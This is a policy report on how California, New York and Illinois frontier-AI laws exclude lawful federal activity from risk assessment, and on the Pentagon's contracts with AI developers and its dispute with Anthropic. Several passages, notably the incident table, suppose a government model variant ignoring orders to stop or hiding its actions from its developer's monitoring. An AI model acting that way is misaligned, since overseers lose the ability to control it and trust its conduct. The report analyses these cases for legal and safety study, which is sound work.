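The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops that ban and adopts California's approach. It repeals the earlier provisions and defines catastrophic risk in almost exactly SB 53's words. Section 1420(3)(b)(ii) excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The text signed in December 2025 had no counterpart to California's exclusion, but the law that takes effect in January does.

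Courts in California and New York could still read the same words differently. On the narrow reading, the exclusion does not cover a model's malfunctions. New York's act supports that reading less than California's does, because it has no instruction to construe the act liberally and its findings refer only to "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", not to malfunctions or loss of control. A developer would therefore have a somewhat better argument in New York that the exclusion covers a malfunction during lawful federal use. In both states, the definition's reference to a model evading the control of its "user" would count against that argument.

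New York's act also has no counterpart to the federal-contract clause. If a federal contract forbids a developer to reveal that a government variant exists, the contract alone would allow the developer to withhold a transparency report in California, but not in New York. The New York act permits the same redactions as SB 53, but they do not help when the variant's existence is secret. The developer could argue that a federal secrecy law overrides the state duty, or that the Constitution bars the state from enforcing it. Neither argument would be strong if the contract term protected only the agency's convenience.

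The difference is greater for incident reports. A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. As in California, the developer must report a fatal loss of control on a military network whether or not the exclusion applies, and the redaction rule does not cover the report. A contractor bound to secrecy would need federal law to excuse it from reporting.

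Some government work may fall outside the act for a different reason. The act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If a developer trained a government variant in California and an agency ran it only in Virginia, the developer could argue that the act didn't cover the variant. That argument would be weaker if a court treated the variant as the same model that the developer sells in New York.

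In other respects, New York's act gives the state more power than SB 53 does. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may make rules to carry it out. Section 1429 lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". In California, the September 2025 amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change SB 53's scope by regulation.

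New York's office could not use this power to change the definition of catastrophic risk, so it probably could not order developers to assess the dangers of lawful federal operations. It has more freedom to request facts that do not depend on the definition. For example, it might require each large frontier developer to report how many of its models no transparency report covers, and why. A developer that had relied on the exclusion would then have to say so, at least in general terms. The Constitution might still prevent the state from demanding details about federal work.

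Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must identify the company's owners and contacts and include any other information the office requires. The filing requirement is not written in terms of catastrophic risk, so a developer whose only customer in New York was a federal agency would still have to file. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

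### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538) has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same exclusion. Its provisions on developers' duties, reporting and penalties contain no exception for conflicts with a federal contract. As in New York, a developer may redact published documents to protect national security but must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

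Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. California dropped its audit requirement in the same amendments that added the exclusion. Illinois has both an audit requirement and the exclusion, which raises the question of whether an auditor could examine the risks that the exclusion leaves out.

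The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the act, which contains the duties on frontier AI frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks. Those duties concern catastrophic risk, so the auditor could not find a developer in breach for not assessing an agency's lawful use of its model for unsupervised cyberattacks.

But the auditor does have to decide whether the exclusion applies. Suppose a developer supplies a federal laboratory with a variant of its model that answers questions about chemical weapons, and publishes test results only for the commercial version. When the auditor asks why, the developer cites the exclusion. The auditor could accept that the exclusion covers the laboratory's lawful research and still conclude that the developer should have assessed the risk of criminals stealing the variant, because theft is not federal activity.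 To conclude this, the auditor would need to know that the variant exists and roughly what it can do.

The act lets auditors see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. In principle, auditors can therefore read passages redacted from the public versions for national security reasons. To protect national security, the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The act does not say that the developer may refuse access altogether.

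Federal secrecy law is the main limit on an auditor's access, since a state cannot grant security clearances. Access also depends on what the developer has, so there may be little to audit if the developer did not test a variant and the agency did not share its own results.

A developer could choose to bring more of its government work within the audit, since section 10 requires it to follow its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework to test every variant, including those built for the military, for signs that the model evades human control, an auditor could check whether it did so. The developer might argue that a promise about excluded risks is not legally part of the framework, because the act defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk. This argument would be weak if the same test also assessed risks from commercial customers.

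The developer must publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive a redacted version, so they might never get a useful account of an auditor's doubts about a secret variant.

### Federal bills

Congress has authority over federal agencies as well as developers, so it would not need to be as cautious as the states. Around the time Newsom signed SB 53, CIO Dive reported on a bipartisan bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models and would require frontier developers to take part. The bill treats national security as a reason to examine models rather than exclude them. The department already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and handles classified information, so it could in principle examine a government variant of a model that a developer could not lawfully describe to a state. But evaluating the model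 would not show how the military uses it. If Congress instead copied the states' definition of catastrophic risk, it would also copy their exclusion, even though it has the power to require assessments of federal operations.

### The laws compared

The table compares the three states' laws with the earlier texts. "Express" means that the text names national security as a ground for redaction.

| Text | Federal-activity exclusion | Federal-contract clause | National-security redactions | Independent audits |
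|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No | Yes, for developers' main duties | Not express, but allowed for public safety and legally confidential information | Yearly from 2026 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | No | Yes, for the whole act | Express | Yearly from 2030 |
| SB 53 as enacted | Yes | Yes, for the whole act | Express | None |
| RAISE Act, first text | No | No | Not express, but allowed for public safety and information that federal law controls | None |
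| RAISE Act, replacement | Yes | No | Express | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | No | Express | Yearly from 2028 |

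## How do defence and intelligence agencies use frontier models, and on what terms?

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI later agreed to put their models on the military's classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on terms because the company refused to let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then excluded Anthropic from its supply chain under two statutes. One federal court has ruled against the Pentagon and another has ruled in its favour.

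### From prototypes to classified networks

In the July 2025 agreements, the companies committed to building prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The planned applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. She also wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

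SB 53's federal-contract clause could apply to Anthropic's own July 2025 agreement, but it probably would not apply where an agency had access to Claude Gov only through a contract with an Anthropic partner.

Most military users use these models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for generative AI. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The OpenAI product is approved for unclassified work, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

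About 3 million military and civilian workers have access to special versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). In September, a senior official said the GenAI.mil portal had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The portal has about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). These figures measure how widely the portal has spread, but not how much of the work is drafting emails and how much bears on military operations.

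The more sensitive work happens on classified networks, and much less is public about them. OpenAI signed an amendment on 27 February 2026 that permits the use of its services across the military's classified networks, and Google and xAI reached follow-up agreements for the same purpose. The Pentagon made further agreements for classified networks in May 2026. By September, The Intercept had obtained only one of these contracts, OpenAI's, and the government had blacked out large parts of it.

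In March the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer gave the department's components 180 days, until around the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models and had begun to deploy "military-tuned" frontier models.

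### What the released contracts show

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's contracts with the four companies and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The documents cover the July 2025 agreements and later amendments.

The pages describe a closer relationship than a software sale. All four agreements allowed the Pentagon to give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on "operational missions and threats", and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI. The companies also agreed to take part in exercises and forecast risks from their products.

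OpenAI's February amendment goes further by providing for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. An engineer posted there might learn a lot about how officers use the model. SB 53 calls for developers to assess "foreseeable" risks, and a developer with staff at a military headquarters can foresee more than one that only supplies a model. But secrecy rules could stop the engineer from telling the colleagues who write the company's risk assessments.

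All four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that this is in tension with the "red lines" on autonomous weapons that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The phrase alone is weak evidence of that tension, because an autonomous system could be a weapon, a supply drone or a program that patches software. The contracts' later deliverables might clarify which is meant, but they are redacted.

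### Government variants

A commercial model's safeguards can hinder legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A government variant is meant to avoid such refusals from the start.

Claude Gov is the best documented of these variants because of the litigation. Anthropic trains both Claude Gov and the commercial version to follow human values and intentions, but the other safeguards differ. Monitoring software on the commercial version can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the software only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

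By January 2026, Anthropic's looser usage policy for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, though it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits. It could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery, and fixing a flaw meant training a replacement.

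A developer in this position depends on its customer to tell it when something goes wrong. If Claude Gov had caused a critical safety incident on a classified network, Anthropic might never have found out, and so might never have had to report it to California.

Less is known about the other variants. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* identifies them as ChatGPT Mil, a day-to-day assistant, and Grok for Government, described as offering "immediate productivity gains". Neither description covers how the variant's refusals differ from those of the commercial product.

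The Pentagon appears to have wanted OpenAI models that rarely refuse requests. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003 defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

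OpenAI says the released text was an earlier draft. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract does not include it. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and days after that said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

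Both parties to the contract therefore deny that the clause is in force, and no executed text contradicts them. But neither had produced the final version when The Intercept published its account. The Intercept had asked only for executed documents, and none of the pages it received were marked as drafts. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but everything under it is redacted. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. Even if the final contract omits the phrase, that would not show how often the delivered models refuse.

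### What the agencies use them for

Official records give more detail on what agencies may do with frontier models than on what they have done. Intelligence analysis is among the uses with better evidence, because intelligence agencies have had access to Claude since 2024 and Anthropic's policy expressly allowed that use. The public evidence for use in military planning is mostly the aims stated in the contracts.

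According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. His answer fits the court record, which says that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model.

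Official sources confirm only part of this. The Pentagon has acknowledged in court that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of the company's technology during a military operation, but the public record does not describe what the model did in that operation.

There is firmer evidence of frontier models being used for cyber defence than for attack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity and gave government partners access. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos at about the same time. The department had declared Anthropic a security risk weeks earlier. OpenAI says its work for the Pentagon includes "vital cyber defense efforts". Claude Gov's policy permitted offensive operations, but this does not show that any took place.

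The nuclear weapons complex also used Claude, but it is unclear for what. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that relied on Anthropic's models. That work could have been payroll or warhead design, and only warhead design would come near SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

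None of these accounts describes a frontier model attacking a network, or choosing and striking a target, without human oversight. The federal-activity exclusion most clearly affects these uses. The New York Times reported in August on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software, but such software is not necessarily a frontier model. If an officer properly reviewed each target that Claude identified in Iran, SB 53 would not have covered the risk even without the exclusion.

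### Anthropic's two refusals

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company that it would first have to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made this general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services.

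Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. It would not permit mass surveillance of Americans, because it believed AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It would not permit lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough yet and a mistake could be grave. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if these terms were unacceptable.

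The Pentagon objected mainly over control. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a "veto power" over the department. That month, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. On that account, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could write the limits into a contract.

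Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also complained in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation, and that it had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that the second complaint referred to a meeting in December, at which Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called the company for authorisation in real time. Anthropic may have seen this offer as flexible, but a commander could reasonably see it as having to telephone a contractor during a battle.

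Michael also complained that Anthropic had grown hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a live operation. The executive had raised the matter with a software vendor. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei told it that the company did not object to that use.

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

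Negotiations nevertheless continued. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Congress wrote them for somewhat different purposes, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

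| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Federal agencies' information technology |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon |

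Judge Lin's case covered the designation under section 3252, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by denying the company a hearing beforehand. She also held that the designation violated section 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do either. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and it no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a way into deployed models.

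She also pointed out that the government had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential to national security days before it declared the company a danger to national security, and that it later sought to work with Anthropic on Mythos. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. At a hearing in July, government lawyers had argued that AI models are too vast and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it would evaluate hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

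The Washington case concerned only section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, then upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, these had stopped the model from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the opinion raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

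The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, but also because they reached different conclusions about whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that they acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, and the First Amendment does not protect that refusal. The officials' own words strongly support Lin's reading, since Michael listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons for the designation. But the contract dispute was also real, and the Pentagon had set out the consequences of refusing before it acted.

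The rulings can coexist as they stand. Lin's decision blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors, so civilian agencies may use Claude and defence contractors may use it in business unrelated to the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Its petition argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for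 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Until then, other developers have a reason to be careful about limiting military use. The majority treated restrictions in both the model and the contract as grounds for the Pentagon's concern. If a developer trains a government variant to refuse certain requests for safety reasons, the Pentagon may cite those refusals as a supply chain risk.

### What the other companies accepted

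OpenAI says it accepted the Pentagon's work and kept its limits. According to Evans, its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions". That list is longer than Anthropic's, but The Intercept concluded that the deal's wording ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had announced were "safety theater".

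Both descriptions of the contract could be accurate, because a clause that forbids unlawful surveillance of Americans does ban surveillance, but only surveillance that is already illegal. An outsider would need the full text to tell whether OpenAI obtained more than this, and the government has redacted the entire "System Oversight" section.

Less is known about the terms for Google and xAI. None of their released documents has an oversight section, but the government had not yet produced their contracts for classified networks, where such a section would most likely appear. Hegseth's January order required every AI contract to include a term allowing any lawful use, and he told Anthropic that other vendors had not raised its concerns. Google and xAI therefore probably accepted the term, but it is not known whether either negotiated any qualifications to it.

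### "Lawful" in the contracts and in SB 53

The any-lawful-use term and SB 53's exclusion both depend on whether a use is lawful. A developer that accepts the term therefore gives up the power to forbid the federal uses whose risks California does not require it to assess.

How much protection the word "lawful" gives depends on how much the law forbids. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic in court, argued that existing law is inadequate for the dangers of AI surveillance. If they are right, an agency could lawfully do much of what Anthropic feared. Even without the exclusion, SB 53 would not have required an assessment of that danger, because surveillance by itself does not kill people or destroy property. Autonomous weapons come closer to the act's definition of catastrophic risk, so the exclusion may matter for them.

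The term that the Pentagon offered Anthropic also covered contractors and subcontractors, but SB 53's exclusion does not cover their own activity. The contract might therefore permit a defence company to use Claude in ways that pose catastrophic risks Anthropic would still have to consider under SB 53.

The contract's permission for lawful use and SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity also differ in who decides what is lawful. The agency makes that judgement in day-to-day use, usually in secret, but the developer has to make its own for the purposes of SB 53. If a court later found an operation unlawful, neither the permission nor the exclusion would cover it, and a developer that cannot see its customer's prompts might first learn of the operation from the court's ruling.

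## What goes unassessed when a model serves these agencies?

SB 53 still applies to a model that a developer supplies to the military. The developer must normally publish a report on the model, follow its own safety framework and tell the state about certain accidents. But it can leave the military's lawful operations out of its risk assessment, and if the model runs on a classified network, the developer may know too little about those operations to assess them.

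For example, a large frontier developer might fine-tune its commercial model to refuse fewer requests about weapons and hacking, then deliver this government variant to a defence agency's classified network. The agency might use it for intelligence analysis and for lawful cyber operations that run without human supervision. If the contract does not conflict with SB 53, the federal-contract clause would not suspend any of the developer's duties.

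### Does the variant need a transparency report?

SB 53's deployment requirements probably apply to a variant of a commercial model made for an agency. The variant is a frontier model if the commercial model was one, and delivering it to the agency, or to a cloud company that hosts it for the agency, counts as deployment.

The developer has two possible ways to avoid the obligation. One is the exception, in the statutory text that AGORA reproduces, for models supplied mainly for development or evaluation. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements were for prototypes, so a developer might argue that its early deliveries were part of development. That argument would be hard to sustain once analysts relied on the model for daily work.

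The other way to avoid the requirement is to deny that the variant is new or "substantially modified". The act leaves each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides this. A developer could choose a test based on computing power, under which light fine-tuning would never count as a substantial modification, even if it removed most of the model's refusals.

Anthropic uses a stricter rule for a different purpose. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026), a voluntary assessment of the dangers from all the company's models, warns that a small amount of fine-tuning can significantly change a model's behaviour. The company would therefore re-test nearly every newly fine-tuned model before wide use. It would exempt only a patch that uses less than 5 per cent of the earlier model's fine-tuning compute and that it has good reason to think won't substantially change the behaviour in question.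 If a framework applied the same rule to refusals, it would cover a variant built to refuse less, however little compute the change took.

None of this applies if the agency fine-tunes the model itself, because the developer has then modified nothing and SB 53 puts no duties on the agency. DW reported that the seven companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May 2026 included Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. Customers can usually alter such models without the maker's help.

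### What the report must contain

Some of the facts the transparency report must give, such as the variant's release date and intended uses, do not depend on catastrophic risk. The public could learn from them that the variant exists and that the developer built it for national security work.

A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and the exclusion mainly affects this requirement. The developer in the example need not assess the danger from the agency's unsupervised cyber operations, so it has no such assessment to summarise. It must still consider other foreseeable and material risks from the same variant. For example, thieves might steal the variant and use it to make a nerve agent, or an analyst might use it to make one for private reasons. On the narrow reading of the exclusion, the developer must also consider whether the variant might escape the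 agency's control.

The exclusion also narrows SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer publicly called the agency's cyber operations safe when its own tests suggested otherwise, it might not violate the act, because lawful federal activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. But a large developer would violate the act if it knowingly and falsely claimed to have tested the variant as its framework requires.

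The framework must also apply to the variant, but it need not explain how the developer handles lawful federal operations.

The summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are less relevant, because they concern only a developer's internal use of its models. They would cover risks from the developer's staff running the variant before delivery, but not from the agency running it afterwards. It is less clear whether they would cover the work of company engineers posted to a military headquarters, though these engineers would usually be helping the agency use the model rather than using it for the developer.

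### Redaction and omission

SB 53's redaction rule also covers details that federal law makes secret, but redacting them still leaves a record. Suppose the developer tests the variant and finds that it would help a thief make a nerve agent. The developer must summarise that result, because theft is not federal activity. It could black out details that would reveal to an enemy what the military's model can do, and note that it had removed weapons test results for national security reasons. If even that note revealed too much, the developer could make it vaguer. It would have to keep the full text for five years, so the Attorney General could try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

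An assessment the developer never made leaves no such trail. A reader who finds nothing about unsupervised cyber operations in the transparency report cannot tell whether the developer relied on the exclusion, thought the risk too small to matter, or overlooked it. A redacted assessment is therefore much better than an omitted one for anyone trying to check the developer's work.

No state official decides in advance whether a redaction is necessary. Anthropic has tried a voluntary check for its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It showed the redacted passages to an internal team, planned to show them to some outside reviewers, and promised to ask both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. A similar check on classified passages would need reviewers with security clearances.

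### Which incidents must the developer report?

The exclusion narrows two of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because those two depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The other two do not use the term.

| Kind of incident | Uses the term "catastrophic risk"? | Example involving the variant | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of weights | No | Thieves copy the variant and use it in an attack that injures one person | Yes |
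| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | A lawful, unsupervised cyberattack kills 60 enemy soldiers, as planned | No |
| Loss of control | No | The variant ignores orders to stop and disables a fire alarm, and a soldier is burned | Yes |
| Deception of the developer | Yes | The variant hides its actions from the developer's monitoring | Only if this demonstrates a materially greater risk that the exclusion does not cover |

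California would learn little from the planned attack about whether the model is defective, but the fire alarm case might reveal a fault that the commercial version shares. This is a reason to require a report for one burned soldier and not for 60 deaths, odd as that may seem.

The fourth kind of incident occurs only when a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's own controls or monitoring. On a classified network, the developer may have neither. If the variant deceived the agency's administrators instead, the incident would not fit this category, even without the exclusion.

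If the developer does learn of an incident on a classified network, its report can be short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Federal secrecy law may forbid the developer from disclosing even these details.

Members of the public can also report incidents, so the burned soldier could in principle file a report, subject to the same secrecy rules. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. From January 2027, it must also send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out names and anything that would compromise national security. The state could therefore receive a report of a serious accident on a military network but include little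 about it in the summary.

### What protection do employees keep?

SB 53 protects safety staff who report either a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. The Labor Code repeats the exclusion of lawful federal activity, which directly narrows the first ground for protection.

Suppose an engineer warns the Attorney General that the agency's cyber operations, though lawful, could kill hundreds of civilians. The first ground probably does not protect her, at least if the danger comes from the operations themselves. If she instead reports that the developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework to run on the variant, the second ground protects her, however the agency was using the model.

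The Labor Code defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the reporting rules do in one respect. Its definition includes theft of a model's weights that causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt. An employee whose job is to prevent such theft is therefore covered.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of state or federal law, whether or not it involves catastrophic risk. SB 53 preserves this protection, including for staff outside the safety teams, and bars developers from making covered employees sign it away. Section 1102.5 could protect the engineer if she reasonably believed that an operation was illegal, but not if she thought it was reckless but legal.

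The anonymous channel that large developers must run has a similar gap. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, an easier standard, but the complaint must still concern a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. None of these rules allows an employee to give classified information to officials who lack clearance.

### What have developers published?

Anthropic has published test results for one government variant, but its June 2025 announcement of Claude Gov included none. Anthropic said the models "refuse less" with classified information and had undergone the same rigorous safety testing as its other models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the models could run in top secret environments.

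Anthropic published the results in its February 2026 risk report. The main Claude Gov model at the time was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, lightly fine-tuned to refuse less in classified settings. Anthropic tested it with an automated audit, in which another AI model probes its behaviour in simulated situations. Claude Gov was significantly more likely than the ordinary model to help with tasks that would normally look like misuse. In some cases, it also helped with tasks for which Anthropic had not meant to reduce refusals. The audit found little or no change in deception or sabotage, and the company saw no specific reason to worry about sabotage.

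The unintended cooperation is the most useful finding for SB 53. Anthropic judged it not highly relevant because the company was asking whether the model might sabotage its users, but it matters a good deal to whether a thief could misuse the variant. Anthropic described the test as lightweight and removed some details to protect intellectual property.

The inventory at the end of the report is less reassuring. Anthropic did not monitor how agencies used Claude Gov. It described the variants' capabilities as "presumably similar" to those of their base models, and listed the alignment of versions other than the Sonnet 4.5 one as "unknown". Alignment here means how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Anthropic had promised equally rigorous testing eight months earlier. It may have tested the older versions in other ways, but an outsider could not tell from the inventory.

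Anthropic did not present any of this as compliance with SB 53. It used "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and explained that it handles the act's definition in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its announcement of that framework lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control as the risks covered, but does not distinguish government variants from commercial models or mention the exclusion. It is unclear whether SB 53 required a transparency report for the tested version of Claude Gov. That depends on how much computing went into it, whether Anthropic delivered it after the act took effect in January 2026, and whether the fine-tuning counted as a substantial modification.

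Anthropic's reporting on its Mythos and Fable models suggests that a developer can report on a restricted model alongside its public counterpart. According to Channel8's *Anthropic Restricts Access to New AI Models Following U.S. Government Order*, Fable 5 uses the same underlying technology as Mythos 5 but restricts some cybersecurity and biotechnology functions. Only government agencies and selected companies could use Mythos 5. Anthropic published a single system card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and included results from cyberattack tests. SB 53 allows this format, so a developer could cover a government variant in a few pages of its commercial model's system card.

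The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI offer some evidence of testing, but no results. The disputed version of OpenAI's contract that The Intercept obtained lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables. If OpenAI did the work, the Pentagon may have detailed results that the public has never seen.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies had a conflict of interest in forecasting the risks of their own products for the Pentagon, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection also applies to SB 53, which relies on developers to assess themselves, but the act at least requires them to publish a summary that outside experts can question.

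The contracts do not show whether the companies' frameworks and system cards cover government variants, or whether any developer relies on the exclusion. Meta was not a party to the July 2025 agreements, so they provide no evidence about its practice. The Pentagon's use of the one variant with published results was ending.

### Three causes of a missing assessment

The exclusion is only one reason an assessment might be missing. The definition of catastrophic risk may not cover the use, or secrecy may keep the developer from learning enough to assess it. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what the developer would have to do if California repealed the exclusion.

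The exclusion is a cause of the assessment gap for the unsupervised cyber operations in the example. Repeal would require the developer to assess the risk and summarise the results if the foreseeable harm was large enough.

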